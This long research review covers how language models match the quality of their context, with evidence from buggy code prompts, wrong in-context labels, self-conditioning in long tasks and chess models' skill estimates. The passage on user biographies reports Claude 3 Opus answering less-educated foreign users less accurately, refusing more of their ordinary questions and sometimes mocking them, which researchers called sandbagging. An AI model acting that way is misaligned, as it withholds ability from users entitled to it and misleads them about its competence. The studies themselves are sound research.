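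A model's own ability is another limit, which suggests why larger models may show larger gaps. *Simulators* describes the skill of a simulated agent as "bounded above but not below by the model's power". A weak model can imitate a careless programmer fairly well but not a careful one.

Suppose a small model has learned so little about programming that it writes bugs in 40% of functions when imitating the careful author and 50% when imitating the careless one. The functions above the task are also weaker evidence of which author it is imitating, because it predicts frequent bugs from both. Its bug rate is about 44% after three clean functions and 47% after three buggy ones, a gap of 3 points compared with 28 in the original example.

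Larger models may also be better at identifying the author. Xie and colleagues compared two models of different sizes that predicted their artificial training data equally well. The larger one learned better from prompts, with 85% accuracy compared to 81%, but the margins of error overlapped, and the two did about equally well with a larger vocabulary.

### What the example leaves out

The figure of 512 comes from multiplying 8 × 8 × 8, which treats the three functions as independent evidence about the author, but they rarely are. A programmer who thinks that Python lists start at 1 may make the same mistake in every function, in which case three bugs are little more evidence than one.

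Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence adds up in a real model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model, whether it would say various statements. Before each question they placed up to 128 sample answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The model's answers fitted this rule, in which N is the number of sample answers:

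log odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α measures how much less each further answer counts. If the answers were independent evidence, α would be 0, but the fit required a positive value. Steering the model's activations added a constant to the log odds, as a heading does in the example above. The full rule predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98, but it has four adjustable numbers and allows only two hypotheses, the persona and its absence. Other explanations of gradual learning might fit the same curves.

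With this kind of discount and α = 0.5, the odds after three buggy functions would be about 37 to 1 instead of 512 to 1, but the predicted bug rate would still be 39%. The rate after three clean functions would rise from 12% to 16%. The main conclusion therefore does not depend on independence.

The order of the functions makes no difference in the example either. But in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Their prompts also joined examples that would not normally follow one another, just as the Codex prompts joined unrelated functions. They proved that a model can still identify the right concept from enough examples if each one provides more information about the concept than the unnatural joins take away.

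The example also assumes that the model can tell which functions are buggy. Chen and colleagues chose subtle bugs, and a model that misses a bug will treat the function as bug-free. Real files often have several authors, and programmers don't fall neatly into two types. The word "author" also has to cover the circumstances of writing, since a careful programmer may write careless code an hour before a deadline.

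Nobody can directly check whether a model gives the right weights to possible authors, because ordinary text has no correct weights to compare them with. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) avoided this problem by using artificial tasks with known answers, and found that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did exact Bayesian inference on them. Transformers can therefore do the calculation, but this doesn't prove that they do it when they read code.

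### Rival explanations

Tests by Jones and Steinhardt showed that models copy from their prompts, but copying would explain the Codex experiment only if the model copied a type of bug and not just a line. The best way to distinguish copying from inference about the author is to test whether flaws in the prompt lead to unrelated kinds of flaws in the output.

Suppose careless authors misspell something in 30% of their comments, and careful authors in 10%. If both kinds of author are equally likely at first, three misspelled comments make the odds 27 to 1 that the author is careless. The predicted bug rate then rises from 22.5% to about 39%, even though the file contains no bugs. If the model only copies patterns, it should produce more spelling mistakes but not more bugs. If it infers the author, the spillover from spelling to bugs should appear only where the two flaws occur together in the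 training data, so an experimenter would need to check that they do. A stricter version of this test, with flaws that cannot apply to the new task, has been tried on coding agents.

Some evidence suggests that spillover also occurs outside code. Andreas describes an experiment with questions that people often answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered this to less than 20%, and one with a truthful expert raised it to 58%. The prompts contained only unrelated questions, so the model could not have copied the answers. It could still have copied a general habit of saying strange things, and the expert prompt also stated that its author wanted to be truthful.

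Another test would keep the buggy functions but attribute them to someone else. A comment could say that they come from a student's homework and that the teacher's own code starts below. The bugs would then be evidence about the student, so most of their effect should disappear if the model is inferring the author. The effect should remain if the model is copying, because the same lines are still in the context. But a remaining effect would not prove copying, since the model might have given the comment little weight.

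Chen and colleagues considered a different kind of rival explanation, a robustness failure in which unfamiliar input confuses the model. They replied that such bugs are common on GitHub. That is persuasive for an off-by-one error, but less so for the prompt as a whole, since few real files contain three unrelated exercises that are all wrong.

Xie and colleagues found that in some experiments, a few correct examples made a model less accurate than no examples, apparently because the prompt's unfamiliar format was distracting. Accuracy recovered with more examples. If buggy functions also do harm by confusing the model, their effect should fade as the model sees more of them, whereas if the model is inferring a careless author, the effect should stay the same or grow. A more direct check could place correct but equally unusual code above the task, such as code with strange variable names.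 Confusion would lower the pass rate as much as buggy code does, while author inference would lower it much less, unless strange names are themselves a sign of careless work.

Model size also helps distinguish the two explanations. Larger models usually handle unusual input better, so if confusion caused the gap, the gap should shrink as models grow, but for Codex it grew. Part of that growth may only reflect the higher scores of larger models, but there was no sign of the effect shrinking.

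A model that matches the file is sometimes doing what the user wants. Programmers often want new code to follow the conventions of the old, and the teacher with the debugging exercise wants more bugs. But this is a strained explanation for the Codex prompts, because the user would have to want functions that contradict their own descriptions, like the planets function.

The formula can include such a user as another type of author, one who writes bugs on purpose. A careless programmer will rarely get a function wrong if it only has to add two numbers, but someone preparing a debugging exercise will put bugs in easy functions too. So if buggy context lowers the pass rate mainly on harder tasks, carelessness is the better explanation.

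An experimenter could also show that the user wants correct code by placing tests for the new function above the task. A model that had been matching the file to please its user would then try to write correct code, while a model imitating a careless programmer would still make mistakes. The comment in the Codex experiment was a rough version of this approach, and its small effect counts slightly in favour of author inference. The results would be more informative with a model trained to follow instructions, because a comment may have little effect on a base model under either explanation.

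## Wrong answers, poor writing and the model's own earlier mistakes

If poor context leads a model to predict a careless author, the effect should extend beyond code. A model that has just read wrong answers should give more wrong answers, and a badly written question might get a worse reply. Researchers have tested both predictions, though many of their tests used assistants instead of base models. Wrong answers in the context clearly make a model's answers worse, but bad spelling in a question has almost no effect. A model's own mistakes matter most in long tasks, because they stay in its context while it works.

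### Wrong worked examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples and then a new case. Some prompts labelled every example correctly, while others labelled every example wrongly in a consistent way, such as calling all positive texts "negative" and all negative texts "positive". The tests covered 14 datasets, eight base models with up to 20 billion parameters, and three models further trained to follow instructions.

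The wrong labels lowered accuracy, and the gap tended to grow with the number of examples. For GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, the gap reached 28 percentage points after 40 examples. But consistent wrong labels could either come from someone who is bad at the task or define a new rule under which "negative" means positive. A model that followed such a rule would be doing what the user wanted.

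Random labels follow no consistent rule, but GPT-J was still 15 points less accurate with them than with correct labels. So roughly half of the accuracy loss does not depend on a consistent rule. That half is better evidence for quality matching than the rest, although part of it may come only from losing the help that correct labels give.

Halawi and colleagues also looked at how the wrong answers arise inside the model. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers and converts the last layer's output into scores for the next token. They used the logit lens, a method that applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, to get the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar until about layer 13 whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. After that, it rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. On all but one dataset,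 the first 16 layers alone were more accurate than the whole model when the examples were wrong.

The table gives the average accuracy of three base models, with the recovered share worked out from it.

| Model | Right labels | Wrong labels | Wrong labels, late layers switched off | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 22% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 37% |
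| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 5% |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's average gain is clearly more than noise. In GPT-J, at least, some of the accuracy was lost because later layers overrode better answers that were present halfway through the computation.

Most of the damage came from attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information forward from earlier tokens. Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J helped as much as switching off the late layers. Halawi and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible, using a toy task in which the examples labelled vegetables as "sport". When the new item was "beet", certain heads attended to the labels of the earlier vegetables and raised the score of "sport". Switching off the five strongest of these heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between right and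 wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, while switching off five random heads barely helped.

These heads copy labels from similar examples, which is closer to the copying that Jones and Steinhardt found in code models than to a judgement about the author. They matter less when the labels have less of a pattern to copy. With half of the labels wrong, removing the heads narrowed the gap by only 15%. This kind of copying could not explain the Codex experiment, where the functions in the prompt solved other problems. It also leaves more than half of the gap in GPT-J unexplained, and an estimate of the author's reliability could account for some of the rest.

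### Reliable and unreliable sources

If the mixture-of-authors account is right, one kind of error should lead to another only where the two occur together in the training data. This is hard to check for a model trained on the internet. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) checked it in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* by training small transformers from scratch on artificial data. These models were trained only to predict text.

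The data consisted of arithmetic equations, each marked with the name of the agent that wrote it. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, for example addition and subtraction. Joshi and colleagues made two versions of the data:

- In one, two agents used the true meaning of all four operators at least 80% of the time, and a third agent mostly used the false meanings.
- In the other, each of these three agents was right about two operators and wrong about the other two, so being right about one operator was little evidence of being right about another.

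Four more agents appeared with only three of the operators, and the model was tested on predicting their answers with the fourth. In the first version, it predicted right answers from agents that had been right about the other three operators and wrong answers from agents that had been wrong. In the second version, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers from the most reliable of the new agents, because the agent most similar to that one had been wrong about the fourth operator.

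The mixture account predicts this result, and copying cannot produce it, because the training data contained no equations by these agents with the fourth operator. The main weakness is that the data named each agent, whereas a model processing ordinary text has to infer the type of author from the text itself.

Joshi and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. When the model was about to answer as the least truthful new agent, a probe read the true answer 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. Another probe read the false answer 96% of the time. The small model apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the agent. If large models do the same, an untruthful context changes which answer they give without removing their knowledge of the true one.

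The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A probe given only the question could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true, but not very well (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%). Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of true answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions gave no improvement, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions. Putting twenty true answers in the prompt, without any training, also helped substantially, but ten did not.

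However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn to answer "no" more often without learning anything about truthful authors. On a separate set of misconceptions, the true answers raised Alpaca's score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while the false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that falsehood spreads to new topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

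### The education of the person asking

An assistant's context includes the user's text, but the user does not write the reply. In 2022, Perez and colleagues placed short biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users before TruthfulQA questions and reported that models answered the uneducated users less accurately, which they called sandbagging. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that Perez and colleagues used a single benchmark and models that the public could not test, and gave no scores for questions without a biography.

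Poole-Dayan and colleagues filled these gaps. They queried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B as assistants, with a system prompt that told them to choose one of the listed answers. In one test they wrote pairs of biographies with nearly the same wording and hobbies, so that little except education differed within a pair. These are the scores on 1,000 science exam questions:

| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
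|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| Educated American | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Less educated American | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Educated Iranian | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Less educated Iranian | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Only Claude showed the pattern that Perez and colleagues reported, and its accuracy dropped sharply only when the biography described someone both less educated and foreign. GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, and it gave the educated American fewer correct answers than the less educated one.

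Claude had ability it did not use, since it answered the same questions correctly for other users. But this does not look like quality matching, because the biographies only described who was asking and contained no wrong answers. Claude lost some of the points by refusing to answer, which counted as a wrong answer. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography. In some refusals it explained that it did not want to mislead someone with the user's background, and in others it mocked the user's supposed way of speaking.

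Post-training may be the cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach an assistant to tell such people what they expect to hear. A base model hasn't been trained on such ratings, so results like Claude's are weak evidence of how a base model responds to its context.

The effect also did not appear in a broader test. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested six assistants, including Claude 3 Opus, by putting educated and uneducated biographies before 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand. Both kinds of biography lowered accuracy by about 1%, and the models did very slightly better for the uneducated users. The questions differed from those of Perez and colleagues, and with 150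 questions per benchmark, the test could easily have missed a drop of 3 or 4 points in a single model. Still, a large and general effect of education would have shown up.

### Typos and formal prose

To test the effect of writing quality alone, an experimenter has to change how well a question is written without changing what it asks. An anonymous conference submission, *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, did this with four of the cheaper assistants of 2026: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small. One model rewrote each question at four levels of complexity, from simple to highly formal, and another checked that the meaning had not changed. The experimenters then added typos to as many as 20% of the eligible words, along with up to seven word confusions such as "could of" for "could have".

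Accuracy moved by at most 3 percentage points. Typos had a significant effect only on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where going from clean text to 20% typos lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. The models answered nearly all of those problems correctly, so accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. On HotpotQA, where the models answered questions about supplied passages and made many more errors, none of the changes had a significant effect. The results apply only to the 13% to 18% of questions that survived rewriting at all four levels.

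The same study tested requests for advice on graduate schools, varying the writing but not the applicant's grades or experience. Typos made the replies shorter and warmer but had no effect on how many schools the models named or how specific the advice was. Formal writing changed the substance, but in the opposite direction from what quality matching would predict. The most formal requests got about 1.3 fewer schools than the simplest ones, and a separate model that saw only the replies rated them as less specific.

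The difference from code probably arises because an assistant does not have to write like its user. Typos in a question are evidence about the user, and the reply comes from a different writer. A base model continuing a badly spelled essay has to predict more text by the same writer, so it could still write a worse essay, and tests on assistants don't rule this out.

Removing words from a prompt lowers accuracy much more than misspelling them. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed words from questions in stages, starting with words such as "the", "from" and "must" and eventually keeping only nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell on the eight models they tested and collapsed at the strictest level. But a question without its prepositions and verbs may no longer contain enough information to answer, so this result is poor evidence about the effect of writing quality.

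Changes in the prompt can also disturb the measurement. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a post about an experiment with Claude models, describes a case in which typos seemed to improve a model's programming. With typos added at a rate of 16% to tasks from BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus's accuracy dropped by 9%, but Claude Haiku's rose by 22%. Haiku's answers got shorter as the typos increased, which is evidence against the idea that hard-to-read text made it work harder. On two other benchmarks, typos lowered Haiku's accuracy.

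Haiku's apparent improvement came from the way its answers were graded. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the grader read only the last block. As the typos increased, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the grader found its solution more often. When the experimenters graded every block, the improvement disappeared. Opus also often wrote several blocks, so its 9% drop may be unreliable too.

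Adeyemi and colleagues found a similar problem. When they told Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, to answer tersely, its score on science and maths questions appeared to rise by 35 points. But the program that extracted the final answer had succeeded on only 49% of the longer replies, compared with 88% of the terse ones. The same error can affect a comparison of good and poor context whenever the context changes the form of the answer as well as its quality. The remedy is to count how often the program finds an answer, separately for each kind of context.

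### The model's own mistakes

In a long conversation, an assistant's earlier replies are part of its context. Unlike the user's typos, they are evidence about the writer of the next reply. If some of those replies are wrong, quality matching predicts more errors, much as a chess-playing language model plays worse after an opening of random moves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning and tested it with a task so simple that a model should hardly ever fail.

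The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user gives one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, and the user starts with "apple" and then gives "chair", the correct replies are 12 and 7. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own to do this.

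Sinha and colleagues ran the task on Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open assistants with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them reply without reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with an artificial history in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make the next reply wrong.

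When the history contained no errors, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. More errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 further. Like the Codex experiment, this comparison changes only the quality of the earlier work.

The scoring would count a model as wrong if it noticed the old errors and went back to the true total, but such corrections are unlikely to explain the result. The model would have to add up about a hundred numbers at once, and without written reasoning even the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested could not reliably add more than six in a single turn.

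Larger models coped better with long histories but not with errors in them. The very large models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but all three got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a downside of learning from examples in a prompt, because larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation, and after a series of wrong totals that may be another wrong total.

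The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used their built-in reasoning mode before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or the models may be less exposed to earlier turns, since the software deletes their old reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Writing out the steps is not enough by itself, because models without this reinforcement learning still self-conditioned when the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

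Other remedies helped less. Asking the model to check its previous total on every turn improved early accuracy for Gemma3, but the extra text filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because the running total sums up everything that came before, and few real tasks can be reduced to one number.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of agents that failed at more realistic tasks. They judged that something similar was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping task WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These figures rest on their reading of other researchers' notes about each failure. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, so the true shares could be much lower.

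### How far a model gets before it fails

A small error rate adds up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the length of task at which the success rate has fallen to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate (s = 0.5), a step accuracy of 98% gives a horizon of about 35 steps, 99% about 69, and 99.9% about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that gains that look tiny on a single-step test can be very valuable in long tasks.

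The formula assumes that step accuracy never changes and that a single mistake ruins the task. Self-conditioning violates the first assumption, but it does not lower the chance of completing a task without error, because the history contains no errors to influence the model until it makes its first mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model errs on 1% of steps before its first mistake and on 10% afterwards. Its chance of completing 69 steps without error is still about one half.

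The formula no longer describes the model after the first mistake. Over 100 steps, the model makes an average of 4.3 mistakes, compared with 1 if its error rate had stayed at 1%. If a reviewer can repair one mistake but not two, the chance of a usable result is 41%, compared with 74% at the constant error rate. The formula also gives the wrong horizon if the step accuracy is averaged over whole runs. This model's average accuracy over 100 steps is 95.7%, which would imply a horizon of 16 steps instead of 69.

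Measuring accuracy only on the first step leads to the opposite error. A first-turn accuracy of 99% would imply a horizon of 69 turns in the running-sum task, but Qwen3-32B, which was nearly perfect on the first turn, had a horizon of less than 15. Self-conditioning cannot explain that shortfall, because a run has no mistakes in its history until the model makes its first one. The model must have become less accurate as the task went on, even when all of its earlier totals were right.

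### What happens to a single error

A mistake in the history can lead the model to carry the wrong value forward or to make new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a follow-up to the work of Sinha and colleagues, scored these two effects separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, had to keep a ledger for 400 steps. Each message contained a record with a short code and two numbers. The model had to number the record, repeat its code and add the two numbers, or flag the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

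Without interference, the model never misnumbered a record in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's replies, at about step 100, to make the record number 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message began with a reminder of the last correct number, the model returned to the right count in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

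Under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used, the replies that continued the wrong count would all be correct, because each number was one higher than the last. The error persisted but did not lead to new counting errors, at least in a step as easy as adding one. Correcting the total would fix this kind of error, but it would not fix self-conditioning, in which the model has become less accurate and would keep making mistakes.

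Serval found only unclear signs that the model became less accurate as the runs went on. On one of the two machines, errors in the codes and sums were about 1.3 times as common after step 200 as before it, but the margin of error ran from 0.8 to 2.3. The model made only a few such errors in each run, so its history contained few mistakes that could cause self-conditioning. False reports of duplicates rose much more, from 1 in the first half of the runs to 39 in the second. But by then the model also had many more codes to confuse, and the experiment cannot separate this from the influence of its earlier replies.

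Extra context also caused errors. A block of irrelevant text before every message led to counting errors in all 20 runs. So did a list of the codes already seen, although this list reduced errors in spotting duplicates. When Serval combined the irrelevant text with a short reminder of the correct count, there were no counting errors in 20 runs, whereas 15 runs had errors without the reminder. However, the reminder came from a program that already had the correct count, and an agent working on a real task often has no such source.

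## How chess models represent the skill of the players they imitate

If bugs in a file lead a model to predict a careless programmer, the model's activations should contain some estimate of the programmer's skill. This is hard to check for code, because programmers have no agreed measure of skill. Chess players do. Their Elo ratings rise when they win and fall when they lose. The difference d between two ratings predicts the share of points that the stronger player will score against the weaker one, with a draw worth half a point:

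expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of about 76%.

Chess programs can also grade individual moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest, searches possible continuations to estimate how much a move changes a player's chance of winning. The chess website Lichess uses a formula in which giving away slightly more than a pawn in an even position lowers that chance from 50% to below 40%. Researchers can therefore measure both how skilled a player is and how well a model plays when it imitates that player.

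### Models trained on game records

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human games from Lichess. Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. Karvonen did not give them the rules, the board or the players' ratings, and did not train them on any other text. They are base models in the sense used for Codex.

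The larger model has 50 million parameters in 16 layers, and the smaller one has 25 million in 8 layers. Both made legal moves more than 99.5% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not reproducing memorized games.

Karvonen then trained probes to predict the skill of the player with the white pieces from the model's activations, which are a list of 512 numbers at each layer. Each probe has two lists of 512 weights, one for weak players and one for strong players. It multiplies the activations by each list, adds up the products, and picks the class with the higher total. This calculation is too simple to work out much about chess by itself, so a probe that succeeds must be reading information the model has already extracted from the game.

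The probe used activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was 90.5% accurate on the larger model. A probe on an untrained network of the same design was 69.3% accurate, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about the text. Training to predict moves therefore raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

These were easy cases, since most players in the data fall between the two groups. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the exact rating, it was off by an average of 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network. Karvonen (2024) also warned in an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, that the probe might be detecting something that only correlates with skill. For example, strong and weak players may prefer different openings.

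The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, whereas a similar probe for piece positions peaked around layer 12 of 16. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the board and some possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate affects which move it selects near the end. This would resemble what Halawi and colleagues found when they gave models false examples, where late layers overrode better answers.

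### Twenty random moves

Karvonen tested the models in 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated about 1300. The larger model scored 69.6% from the usual starting position, but only 16.7% when games began with 20 random moves. The smaller model's score fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

The mixture-of-authors account predicts such a fall. Players who begin with 20 random moves are almost certainly weak, so a good predictor of human games should give weak moves a higher probability after such a start. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as weak. But the probe had only two possible outputs, "weak" and "strong", and its training data contained only games between people. It might have classified any strange input as weak, so this result needs support from another kind of test.

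Luck is unlikely to explain the 16.7% score. Random moves can give one side a winning position before the game properly starts, but this would pull both sides' scores towards 50%, not far below it. The random moves also had little effect on Stockfish's own results. Its level 2 scored 81.2% against its level 0 both from the usual starting position and after 20 random moves.

### Adding a skill vector

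A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained a model on the same Lichess games, along with a probe that read the position of every piece from the model's activations. The model then played an opponent that chose its moves to maximize the probe's errors. Only 19% of the model's illegal moves in these games would have been legal on the board as the probe read it, so the activations usually contained enough information to rule out the illegal moves the model made.

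Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and earlier layers give different results. Karvonen subtracted the probe's weights for a piece from the model's activations, to delete that piece from its internal board, and checked whether the next moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, 41% of the smaller model's moves were legal on that board. Editing the best single layer, in the middle of the network, raised this to 85.5%, but editing the last layer raised it only to 42.5%. Apparently the model uses its internal board in the middle layers, and what a probe finds in the last layer is largely left over from them.

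Karvonen used a similar edit to find out whether the models use their estimate of skill. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The result is the skill vector p, a list of 512 numbers that points from weak play towards strong play. While the model was playing, he added a multiple of this vector to its activations x at several layers:

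x′ = x + αp

The number α sets the size of the change. Suppose there were two activations instead of 512, with averages of (3, 1) in strong games and (1, 2) in weak games. The skill vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at α = 0.5 would change activations of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), halfway to the strong average. Subtracting it would move them in the opposite direction. If α is too large, the model outputs random characters, so Karvonen used only settings that kept more than 98% of moves legal.

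The table gives the models' scores against Stockfish.

| Model and start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, usual position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, usual position | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector raised the larger model's score by 26.5 points after random openings, but by only 2.7 from the usual starting position. If the vector simply made the model a better player, it should have helped a lot in both settings. The difference suggests that the random moves had lowered the model's estimate of the players' skill and that the vector partly restored it.

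Karvonen has another explanation for the small gain in ordinary games. The average player in the training data was rated 1690, above the model's own level, so a model imitating that player was already playing about as well as it could. This comparison is rough because Lichess ratings may be a few hundred points higher than ratings elsewhere.

The large drops after subtracting the vector are weaker evidence, since many kinds of damage would make a model play worse and very few would make it play better. Karvonen also tried several layers and values of α and reported the best results. That selection could account for some of the 2.7-point gain in ordinary games, but it could not produce a gain of 26.5 points across 5,000 games. A second vector, built from the probe's weights instead of the averages, brought the larger model to 42.2% after random openings, almost the same score as with the first.

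### The missing half

The larger model's recovered share is (43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7), or 50%, and the smaller model's is 46%. Converting the scores to ratings with the Elo formula gives similar shares. The random moves lowered the larger model's rating by about 420 points, and the vector restored about 230 of them, or 55%. The smaller model recovered 54%.

Karvonen suggested that the larger model has more latent ability, because the vector multiplied its score by 2.6 and the smaller model's by only 2. The larger model did have more to regain, but both models regained about the same share of what they had lost.

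Karvonen's *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether a better edit could recover the missing half. The vector is crude because it makes the same change at every character of every game, whatever the position. It also comes from games between people, and even weak players on Lichess are much better than someone who moves at random. Making up the whole difference might require an α large enough to disrupt the model.

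The models may also handle strange positions badly for reasons unrelated to skill. Balogh and Jelasity had their Lichess model play against an opponent that moved at random. The model made an illegal move in 10.7% of games after openings from real games, 24.4% after 20 random moves, and 49.5% after 60. Imitating weak players cannot explain this, because Lichess does not accept illegal moves, so the training data contained none. The model must have lost track of the board or the rules.

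The evidence for this is mixed, though. After 20 random moves, illegal moves occurred in 28.7% of games, but this fell to 20.3% when the opponent instead played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) trained a larger chess model, Allie, on 91 million games. Allie ranked a legal move first in 99.9% of positions from random games, and in 96.6% when its king was under attack. These rates are per move rather than per game, however, and even an illegal-move rate of 0.5% would produce an illegal move in about a quarter of games in which the model moves 60 times.

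A model can also follow the rules in a strange position and still play it poorly. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model. It consistently chose legal moves, and often good ones, in puzzles unlike its training data. But it was weaker than programs that search ahead in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in a random arrangement. Nobody has made a bad move at the start of a Chess960 game, so any difficulty the model has there comes from the position itself.

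The share of the loss that the skill vector recovers is harder to interpret here than in the Codex experiment, because random moves also change the position the model has to win from. The proper comparison would be the model's score from those same positions if it represented the players as strong. If that score were 60% instead of 69.6%, the skill vector would have recovered 61% of the loss.

### A model that is told the rating

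*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 169 million Lichess games to predict the move that a person with a given rating would make, mistakes included. The model gets the current position and both players' ratings, but not the earlier moves. The ratings fall into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Because position and rating are separate inputs, an experimenter can keep the position fixed, change only the rating, and see how the same network imitates a weaker or stronger player.

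The model does not have to infer who is playing, but it still has to produce a weak player's move. It might not compute what it needs for a good move, or it might compute this and not use it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these happens, using 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at the lowest rating but plays the best move from some higher rating upward.

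They first trained probes for 172 yes-or-no chess concepts that a program can compute from the board. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others cover patterns such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

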